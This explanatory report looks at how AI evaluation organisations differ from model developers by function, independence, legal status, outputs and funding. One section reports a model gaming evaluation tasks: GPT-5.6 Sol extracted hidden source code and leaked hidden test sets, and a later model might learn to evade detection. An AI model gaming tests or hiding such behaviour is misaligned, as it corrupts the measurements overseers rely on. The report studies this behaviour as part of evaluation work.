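# Criteria for Distinguishing AI Evaluation Organisations from Model Developers

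## The organisations and the three questions asked about them

An AI evaluation organisation mainly measures the capabilities, behaviour or risks of AI models and reports its findings. A model developer trains AI models for use or release. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice because the large developers all test their own models, some evaluators also offer software products, and some companies both supply developers with training data and publish rankings of the finished models. The distinction became legally and commercially important during 2026, when Connecticut, Illinois and California passed laws giving outside assessors a formal role, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began giving one such assessor access close to that of its own staff.

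### Models, training and tests

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, plus the software that uses them to turn an input (such as a question) into an output (such as an answer). Training sets the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, explains that the developer passes huge amounts of text, images or other data through a network of connected nodes, and an algorithm adjusts the weights, which are the strengths of the connections, when the network makes mistakes. Nobody writes the resulting abilities in by hand, so anyone who wants to know what a model can do has to test it.

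Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller body of data to change how it behaves, costs far less. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a general model on its own discharge letters so that it drafts new ones in the hospital's format. Fine-tuning is also useful to evaluators, because a little extra training can bring out abilities that a model does not show at first.

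An evaluation is an empirical test of a model, or of a system built on one, to establish what it can do, how it behaves and what risks it carries. For example, METR, a non-profit evaluator, tested Claude Mythos Preview before Anthropic released it. According to an outside summary page titled *METR*, the evaluators gave the model an unpublished machine-learning research problem and counted how many of five key insights it could rediscover. It found four, while an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found two. METR estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to come up with the same ideas, test them and implement them. The evaluators also noted weaknesses that the count did not show, including poor judgement about which ideas were good and overconfidence in its conclusions.

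Who runs such a test affects how far outsiders can trust it. In the strict sense, a company that assesses its own product is a first party, a contractor it hires to do so is a second party, and an outsider it has not hired is a third party. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how people report faults in AI systems, calls independent third-party evaluation a cornerstone of AI accountability. Many writers use "third party" more loosely. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues) counts among third parties some organisations that depend on continuing demand from the companies they assess. Under the strict definition, any that those companies hire would be second parties. In the looser and more common usage, a third-party evaluator is one that is neither the developer of the assessed model nor part of the same company, so the term does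 not establish that the evaluator is independent.

### The kinds of organisation

Six kinds of organisation come up again and again in this field.

- Product labs train models and earn their income by selling access to them or to products built on them. OpenAI and Anthropic are examples.
- Non-profit evaluators test models that other people build. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies the most advanced AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It lives on donations.
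- For-profit evaluators do similar work as a business. Apollo Research, known for testing whether models deceive the people overseeing them, also offers a monitoring product called Watcher.
- Government institutes test models on behalf of a state. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute and, in the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their tests before release have turned up safety problems that developers then fixed, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing*.
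- Forecasting and data bodies collect figures on AI progress and estimate what will happen and when. Epoch AI tracks such things as computing power and test scores. The Forecasting Research Institute gathers predictions from experts and skilled forecasters, and helped to produce the capability forecasts in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.
- Data vendors sell developers the material that goes into training. Scale AI is one, and it also runs public leaderboards that rank models.

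This list can only group organisations by their main work, and some do more than one kind. Epoch AI is listed for its data and forecasts, but it also tested Claude Mythos Preview before release, alongside METR. Scale AI's position is more awkward because the developers whose models appear on its leaderboard may also buy training data from it.

### Function, relation and legal status

Disputes over whether an organisation counts as an evaluator often treat three separate questions as one: what the organisation mainly does (its function), whether it is independent of the company it assesses (its relation to that company), and what duties the law places on it (its legal status).

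The three questions concern an organisation's function, its relation to a particular company, and its legal status. Function is a property of the organisation as a whole. Relation is specific to each company, so a firm with a large contract at one lab and none at another may be compromised with respect to the first but independent of the second. Legal status depends on the place and the statute, and it can change suddenly even if the organisation does nothing differently.

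A lab's internal test team can be classified differently depending on which question is asked. Its function is evaluation, and it may be very good at it. Thurnherr and colleagues observe that much of the expertise and data needed to develop evaluations is in the private sector. But the team works for the company whose product it tests, and Brundage and colleagues describe how this puts pressure on safety staff to narrow their tests or sign off early to keep a release on schedule. In law, the team is ordinarily just part of the company, so if a statute requires safety testing, the company is responsible for it.

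In 2026 Anthropic and METR both assessed risks from Anthropic's models, Anthropic as the developer and METR as an outside reviewer. Anthropic published a Risk Report in August, with a section on the dangers of automating AI research. METR then examined that section using a private version of the report and other non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) partly differed from Anthropic's view. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but also considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

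However, Anthropic decided what to share with METR and could redact non-public information from the published review. METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings relied on the redacted information. Independence is therefore a matter of degree, and it has several components. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluation as work in which evaluators can use their own judgement on methods and interpretation and can communicate their findings without undue influence, whether from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers, data and model access for the tests. The paper adds the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and enough institutional continuity to keep doing so.

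Adan and colleagues open with a 2025 joint testing exercise on AI agents. Researchers from Kenya's AI Safety Institute built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated test data into Kiswahili and were credited as co-authors. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and there is no published record of Kenya running the models. Adan and colleagues note that this does not settle whether Kenya could have repeated the evaluation alone. The case does show that an organisation can contribute a great deal to an evaluation without having authority over it.

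Evaluators can also differ in legal status. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) traces American legislation on independent verification organisations (IVOs), which a public authority has licensed or designated to assess AI systems. Under California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, an organisation can obtain the designation from the state's Government Operations Agency by demonstrating expertise, independence and documented methods. The law does not require any developer to hire an IVO. An evaluator could therefore do careful, independent work for years without official standing, then gain that standing without changing how it works.

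### Why an evaluation is not yet an audit

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI models, systems or the organisations that operate them. "Verification" means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a stated amount of training compute. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. An evaluator can run a test and report a score without being in a position to give such assurance.

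In 2023, OpenAI gave early access to GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where METR began as a team. The team studied GPT-4 and did similar work on Claude, and some people came to think of it as an auditor. METR corrected them in 2024, writing in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that nobody should consider it to have "audited" either model. The work consisted of informal pilots or research collaborations under a non-disclosure agreement, so METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to share its findings outside the labs. There was also no formal expectation that the findings would affect whether a model was deployed.

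ARC's access was also limited. According to OpenAI's system card, the technical document that accompanied GPT-4, ARC tried several early versions but could not fine-tune them and never had the version that OpenAI released. The released version had improvements relevant to some of the limits ARC had seen, including better problem-solving. The card stated that a reliable judgement about risky capabilities would require tests on the final model and fine-tuning by ARC.

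METR was already an evaluator by function when it tested GPT-4, but it lacked access, a right to report and any formal part in the decision. Some of this has since changed. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Even so, auditing of AI companies is at an early stage. Brundage and colleagues, who grade audits on a four-step scale of assurance, wrote in January 2026 that the best current practice in AI was at the lowest step. At lower steps, auditors rely more heavily on what the company tells them.

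### What depends on the label

Being called an independent evaluator most immediately affects whether a developer will admit an organisation as an embedded evaluator, which works with the developer on a continuing basis and has access resembling an employee's. Since September 2026, several organisations have been competing or preparing for that role. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reported that the company had taken steps towards becoming an embedded evaluator. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that at a minimum no frontier AI company should own or govern the evaluator, the two should have no other significant business together, and no payment should depend on the findings. Anthropic's criteria include expertise and a bar on holding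 equity in the assessed company.

These tests mostly concern an organisation's relations with labs. An organisation that earned substantial fees by training models for a lab would conflict with the letter's rule on other business, even if nine-tenths of its staff worked only on evaluation. An organisation need not be a specialist evaluator to be considered. Anthropic has taken on Accenture, a consulting firm, and is in early talks with Hugging Face, whose main business is hosting models and datasets.

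The label also determines an organisation's legal duties to the public. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits of catastrophic risk from 2028, and California's AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. An organisation that both trains models and conducts audits may be subject to more than one set of rules, and statutes differ on how much training makes an organisation a developer.

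Donors and staff have a stake too. METR asks the public to fund measurement and risk assessment, and it refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. People who donate on those terms, or who work there instead of at a lab, presumably believe that the work will check AI development rather than add to it. If an evaluator began training models for clients, that belief might become false even though the mission statement stayed the same. Critics already doubt that evaluators are separate from developers. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum are closely tied to industry and to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much work on AI risk. One of its examples is Page Hedley, who runs the member organisation Guidelight, formerly advised OpenAI on policy and ethics,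 and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute. A past job does not prove bias, but rules about ownership and contracts would not cover such ties.

Finally, readers judge a published result partly by who produced it, and they must rely on this most when they cannot see the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. An outsider who accepts those conclusions therefore relies considerably on METR's competence and independence.

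People disagree about how much trust any assessor can earn at present. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" implied more than the science could support. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. On that view, even a fully independent body with a state licence could give less assurance than the word "audit" suggests.

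## What evaluators, forecasters and product labs produce

The simplest way to sort these organisations is by what they produce, and this gives the right answer in most cases. But many produce more than one kind of thing, so the criterion depends on identifying an organisation's main output, which can be difficult.

### How METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model in the summer of 2026, before its public release. OpenAI gave the evaluators API access to the model, which ran on OpenAI's computers. They could use the final version and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards, and could read the raw chain of thought, the model's written reasoning before it answered. OpenAI also provided a guide to setting up its Codex coding software and updated answers to a questionnaire from METR's pilot Frontier Risk Report. The team received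 more than it had for GPT-4 in 2023, but the listed access still did not include fine-tuning.

For the test, the evaluators used their standard set of 228 tasks, which METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each one. To find out how hard a task is, METR usually pays skilled people to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours.) These times are less reliable for the longest tasks, because METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and the other times are estimates.

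METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the usual procedure for running a model on these tasks. The evaluators connect the model to a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and passes messages back and forth. They test this setup on a small separate set of tasks and fix any failures it causes. Then they start six independent runs of each task in the main set, about 1,000 runs in all. This takes a day in theory, but the whole process takes at least one or two weeks because the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need repairs and people have to check the results. They look especially for runs in which the model scored well without properly solving the task. Language models and keyword searches flag some of these runs, staff flag others by hand, and several reviewers decide the scores.

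METR then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task. It can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the time a human expert needs, h is the model's "50% time horizon" and β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks and has nothing to do with how long the model itself works, which is usually much less. It is also an average over very uneven results. GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

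The procedure broke down at the checking stage for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested on the same type of scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of a hidden test set. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated.

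| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour was the same in each case. Leaving the cheating out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement, and it also considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks.

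METR still believed that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks and would not make fully automated AI research possible. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR's main finding therefore relied on the developer's numbers and on something close to a forecast, while its own test mostly showed how hard the model was to measure.

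METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It accepted the implication that a later model that seems much better behaved may only have learned to avoid detection. Ruling that out would take deep access to OpenAI's internal systems, which a test of this kind does not provide.

METR published the results on 26 June 2026, after OpenAI's communications and legal teams had reviewed and approved the text. METR said the review did not change its conclusions or tone, but told readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight that the public could rely on.

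Other recent METR evaluations have produced judgements more than scores. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of API access, used five tasks, and asked whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It did not check whether the model had crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policies. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) relied mainly on one task, a constrained contest to train a small language model quickly, plus a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

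### How forecasters reach their estimates

Forecasting organisations can work from data, from people's opinions, or from both. Epoch AI mainly works from data. It collects figures on AI models from research papers, company announcements and published test scores, and fills the gaps with estimates. For example, the number of calculations needed to train a language model is roughly

6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens in the training data)

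where a token is a word or part of a word. A model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore need about 6 × 10^24 calculations. If a company does not publish these numbers, Epoch AI can sometimes work from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. It then plots the estimates against release dates on a logarithmic scale, where steady percentage growth appears as a straight line, and the slope of the line gives the growth rate. In 2024 it found that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four to five times a year. Extending the line into the future gives a forecast, provided that whatever drove the growth continues.

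Epoch AI does something similar with test scores. Few models have taken all the same tests, so a plain average would be misleading. The Epoch Capabilities Index assigns each model a capability level and each test a difficulty level, and adjusts these levels to reproduce the known scores as closely as possible. Two models with no tests in common can then be compared through other models that took some of each one's tests.

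Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its figures directly from analysis by METR, an evaluator, so any mistake in METR's figures would also appear in Epoch AI's.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have been unusually accurate in past forecasting contests. The panel answers new questions every month and is due to run for three years. Participants also explain their answers, and Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.7 million words of these explanations. They found that the variation in experts' forecasts came about equally from individual experts' uncertainty and from disagreement between experts.

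The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on the eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. One question concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defined as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of human professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, judged by human performance in 2025. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. Participants first estimated the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. They then estimated when this would happen if it did.

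The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive this century. Assuming it does, the median expert gave a one-in-four chance of AGI by 2039, an even chance by 2050 and a three-in-four chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with an even chance by 2047 on the same assumption. Someone who holds both of the median expert's views therefore thinks the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (half of 80%), not 50%.

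Surveying the same people again also shows how their opinions change. In mid-2025 and again in this survey, participants forecast how much AI would matter by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among those who answered both times, the average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, but hardly changed for the public.

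The panel also predicted METR's measurements. When the survey began, the longest task length at which any model succeeded 80% of the time was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Forecasters and evaluators are therefore less separate than they appear from their outputs, since METR's figures were both the evidence for these forecasts and the means of scoring them.

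### What a product lab produces

A product lab mainly makes things that people can use. GPT-5.6, for example, is a family of three models. OpenAI describes Sol as the flagship, Terra as a cheaper option and Luna as the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI keeps the weights and sells access to the models. According to Enterprise DNA's *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Out. What Safety Testing Revealed*, Sol went on public sale on 9 July 2026 at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. Labs also build applications on their models, such as chatbots and coding agents. Some release their models' weights so that other people can run the models on their own computers.

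OpenAI also published test results for Sol, but it was announcing a product, and a good score helps to sell one. R&D World reported that OpenAI led its announcement with a record score of 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, and that a mode using several agents raised the score to 91.9. METR, which had tested the same model, declined to endorse any single number.

### What happens when the findings are wrong

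One way to tell which output matters most to an organisation is to ask what it would lose if its published findings proved wrong.

An evaluator has little to offer besides its findings, so without them it would lose much of its reason for existing. In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its use of regularisation, a statistical technique that stops a fitted curve from following noise in the data. METR (2026) reported that the correction lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones.

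METR publishes much of its data and code, so outsiders have also been able to check its figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the estimated speed of progress changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons of individual models were less stable, rising by 28–47% when people's failed attempts were taken into account. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Both analyses give reasons to trust the trend more than any one model's score.

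Other critics object to how people use the measurements. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from Epoch AI's index and METR's data with figures on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats these horizons as predictions about ordinary jobs, but less of a problem for METR's measurements, because METR warns that its tasks are tidier than most real work and need much less background knowledge. An evaluator can still lose credibility when others draw conclusions that its results don't support.

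Forecasters can lose their reputation for accuracy, although this may take a long time. Nobody can score a forecast about 2050 for many years, so their reputation depends on questions that resolve sooner. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Such forecasts are commonly graded with the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. These forecasts would score about 0.95 and 0.84, while a guess of 50% would have scored 0.25. One bad miss does not discredit a forecaster who answers hundreds of questions, but a series of misses that all underestimated AI progress would be more worrying.

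A survey organisation can also collect answers correctly but report them wrongly. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an early report from its panel after readers found an error in how it had presented a question asking people to predict what other panellists would later think. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the forecasting company Good Judgment argues that the institute's blog post about another survey made superforecasters sound more optimistic about AI's forecasting ability than the full report did.

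A lab has more to fall back on. If its benchmark scores are inflated, customers can still try the model and decide whether it is worth the price. The lab may lose some trust, but it keeps its weights, computers and customers. However, if a lab wrongly concludes that a model is safe to release, the harm could be far greater than any from an evaluator's faulty graph. This question therefore helps show what an organisation depends on to survive, but not whose errors matter most to everyone else.

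### Where the outputs overlap

Labs publish many evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers weapons-related knowledge, AI research, cyberattacks, child safety, political bias and the model's behaviour as an agent. Some of the results are unflattering, such as a set of security tests in which the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. This is real evaluation work, and if publishing evaluations were the only criterion, Anthropic would count as an evaluator. The card also includes METR's summary of its own tests on Opus 5.5, so that text is part of both organisations' output.

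In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results. OpenAI reported that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in tests for made-up facts. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused much less often but gave more wrong answers. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, while o3 did well on most of the tests.

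Each company was a third-party evaluator of the other in the loose sense, although the two were direct competitors. The exercise did not change either company's main work, so an organisation can carry out a third-party evaluation without being an evaluation organisation.

Cognition is a smaller company with a similar mix of outputs. It sells a coding agent called Devin and publishes FrontierCode, a benchmark that grades AI-written code on whether a software project's maintainers would accept it. Developers can use the results to compare models from several labs. The benchmark also draws attention to the kind of work Devin does, and a company could use similar tasks as RL environments to train a model. Cognition is a product company because its main output is Devin, regardless of the benchmark's quality.

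Evaluators also make software. The UK AI Security Institute developed Inspect, a free, open-source framework for building and running tests. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, makes Docent, which helps researchers search long records of what AI agents did and find unusual behaviour. METR built its own testing platform, Vivaria, in 2023 and replaced it with Inspect in January 2026. When METR compared the two on the same tasks, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with Vivaria. The testing software is part of the measuring instrument, so building it is part of evaluation. An evaluator that charges for its software, as Apollo Research does for its monitoring product, has a different source of income but still isn't producing a new AI model.

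Forecasters also run tests. The Forecasting Research Institute maintains ForecastBench, which measures how well language models predict real events. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that rank highest on its capabilities index.

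Evaluators also make forecasts. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters about what would happen if AI sped up AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR also publishes personal predictions. In January 2026 she expected the longest 50% time horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explained that this already looked too low because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, more than twice the previous record. The line between evaluating and forecasting is therefore quite blurred, but this causes fewer problems than the line between evaluating and building, because neither evaluating nor forecasting creates a new model.

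### How to measure the main output

If most organisations produce several things, identifying an organisation's main product requires a measure. Staff time, spending and publications are the obvious choices, but they can give different results. For example, an organisation might have 40 staff who cost $200,000 each, with 30 evaluating models and ten training models for clients. It spends $1 million on computing for tests and $12 million on computing for training. It publishes 20 evaluation reports a year and keeps its client work confidential. Its main product is evaluation if measured by staff time or publications, but training if measured by total spending, which is $7 million for evaluation and $14 million for training.

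| Measure | Evaluation | Training | Resulting label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time | 75% | 25% | Evaluation organisation |
| Spending | $7 million (33%) | $14 million (67%) | Model developer |
| Publications | 20 reports (100%) | none (0%) | Evaluation organisation |

Publications are the easiest of the three for an outsider to count, and probably the worst guide. They leave out confidential work, which includes most of what a developer does for its clients. The count also depends heavily on what is classed as an evaluation. METR listed 14 posts on its updates page between January and early November 2026, and only two were evaluations of particular models. Four reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, and two described tests of companies' monitoring systems. The remaining six included Senate testimony, a funding announcement and an account of two security incidents. Evaluations made up 14% of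 the posts if only the first two are counted, and 57% if the reviews and monitoring tests are included. The page also left out some of METR's work, including its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.

Spending is better at revealing large training projects, but computing is so expensive that it can hide what most of an organisation's staff do. Donated computing distorts the spending measure further. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided it with access and tokens. If a lab donated the $1 million of computing that the imaginary organisation uses for tests, evaluation would fall from 33% to 30% of the organisation's spending, although its work would not change.

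Staff time is probably the best single measure of what an organisation mainly does, because it follows the work directly and depends less on prices or publicity. It should be measured as a share of the total, since a large lab could employ more evaluators than a whole non-profit does and still devote most of its effort to building and selling models. But outsiders rarely have the figures, and staff time can understate the importance of training, because a few engineers with a large computing budget can produce a powerful model. In the imaginary organisation, the ten people who train models are easy to overlook in a headcount, and their paying clients might include a lab whose models the other thirty assess.

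## Who pays, and what the payment changes

Income is the second criterion. Outsiders can often check it more easily than staff time, because investors announce their deals and some non-profits publish donor lists. Many evaluators combine grants, contracts, investment and free computing, so they don't fit neatly into either of the groups people tend to assume, in which donation-funded organisations are watchdogs and those taking money from AI companies are part of the industry.

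### Where the money comes from

METR is funded mainly by donations. It lists supporters including The Audacious Project (a funding initiative run from the conference organisation TED), The Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. The UK AI Security Institute has also given it money, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on loss-of-control risks. METR has never accepted funding from AI companies.

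METR has tightened its rule on donations from lab employees. In an earlier fundraising appeal, it was open to them as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and the donations made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out all such donations.

METR describes the free tokens it gets from AI companies as significant, and it uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Several companies have given METR ongoing access even when it was not evaluating anything for them.

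Epoch AI also relies mainly on donations, but it works for AI companies too. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. It provided about 96% of the roughly $50 million in gifts with a stated sum since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026.

The same page lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic among the organisations Epoch AI has worked with, but does not list what each paid. Epoch AI aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that donors do not subsidise its clients. It also asks for full editorial independence over anything it can publish.

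Apollo Research moved in the other direction. In January 2026 it left the non-profit that had hosted it and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) announced a first round of investment, led by the venture firm 50Y, to fund a separate product team that would start with tools for monitoring AI agents. Apollo also bought intellectual property from the non-profit at a price set by an outside valuation firm. Philanthropy still pays for some of Apollo's governance work and research.

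To protect its purpose, Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board as "mission seats". Their holders must be independent of the company and its funders, and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, took the first of these seats, when the board had three members. If each director has one vote, mission directors would hold one vote of three on that board and two of six on a six-member board, so they could not block a decision without support from other directors.

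Taxes fund government institutes. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues put the UK AI Security Institute's funding at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100. They estimated that METR had 21 to 50 employees and Apollo 15 to 20. CAISI had substantially fewer resources than the UK institute.

The largest commercial evaluator is probably Arena, which ranks models by asking the public to vote between their answers. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by June 2026 the company was earning money from paid evaluations at a rate of $100 million a year. The rate had been $30 million in January. According to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October. Lightspeed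 and Khosla Ventures led the Series B. Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and Lightspeed led a funding round for Anthropic in 2025, so some of Arena's owners have also invested in companies it ranks.

### How payment could affect a result

Fees give an evaluator a reason to keep the customer. This can affect an evaluation even if nobody fakes anything, because the work involves many small judgements, such as whether to run one more test or how to describe an ambiguous result. Much depends on how large the fee is relative to the evaluator's income. If an evaluator earns $10 million a year and $4 million comes from one lab, losing that lab could mean dismissing two-fifths of the staff. If the lab pays $300,000, the evaluator can afford to lose its business.

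Free access to models can make an evaluator dependent on a developer even if the developer pays it nothing. The tokens may not be worth much. If an evaluation consists of 1,000 runs, and the model reads 5 million tokens and writes 200,000 in each run, it would cost $31,000 at the public price of GPT-5.6 Sol, which a well-funded non-profit could pay. But no one can buy access to an unreleased model at a public price. Brundage and colleagues point out that assessors need good relations with developers to get future models, and so may feel pressure to avoid findings that could put this access at risk. METR's refusal of fees does not address this problem.

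Shares are another possible source of bias. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, note that some people with the skills to assess models come from AI companies and usually cannot sell their shares for a time. They may therefore join an evaluator with much of their savings tied to a company it tests. Organisations can also hold shares. Epoch AI invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks because it expects them to gain value in the scenarios where its work matters most. The holdings are a reasonable hedge and part of a diversified portfolio, but they mean that an organisation which publishes forecasts of AI growth gains financially if investors believe in that growth.

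The effect is probably small. If Epoch AI held $2 million in such stocks and one of its reports raised their price by 1%, it would gain $20,000. An employee with $2 million in a single lab's shares has more reason to care about a report on that lab, since one bad safety finding could affect the lab's share price much more.

Staff may also hope to work for a lab later, which Koivula and Tlaie compare to regulators taking jobs at firms they once oversaw. The temptation is strong because labs pay so well, and METR has said that fundraising limits its hiring for the same reason. METR now offers base salaries competitive with those at top AI labs, according to its *Careers* page. This makes leaving less attractive but requires METR to raise more money. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between industry and auditing.

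Donors can also influence results, possibly towards alarming findings. People who fund an evaluator because they fear AI may be less enthusiastic about a report that finds little danger. Epoch AI does not advocate policies and takes no position on whether AI progress is good, but an organisation that gets nearly all its donations from one funder would find it hard to ignore that funder's priorities.

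Donors can also have ties to labs. Jaan Tallinn, who gave Epoch AI $600,000, was an early investor in Anthropic and DeepMind. He is also the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has supported both Epoch AI and METR. A rule against donations from lab employees would not cover donations from lab investors.

Tax funding removes the commercial motive but adds a political one. A government that hopes to attract AI companies may not want its own institute to embarrass them. Kalkar and colleagues, discussing bodies that would oversee evaluators, also warn about political shifts, funding restrictions and limits on government salaries. Salary limits matter a great deal when AI labs are competing for the same staff.

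### What METR and Apollo require of themselves

In the public statement of its conflict-of-interest policy, METR commits to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing any that remain in the relevant assessment. METR also says it takes no payment for its risk assessments. Its report on GPT-5.6 Sol opens with a note about its non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's approval of the text. Such disclosure lets readers discount the findings accordingly, but it doesn't remove the conflict.

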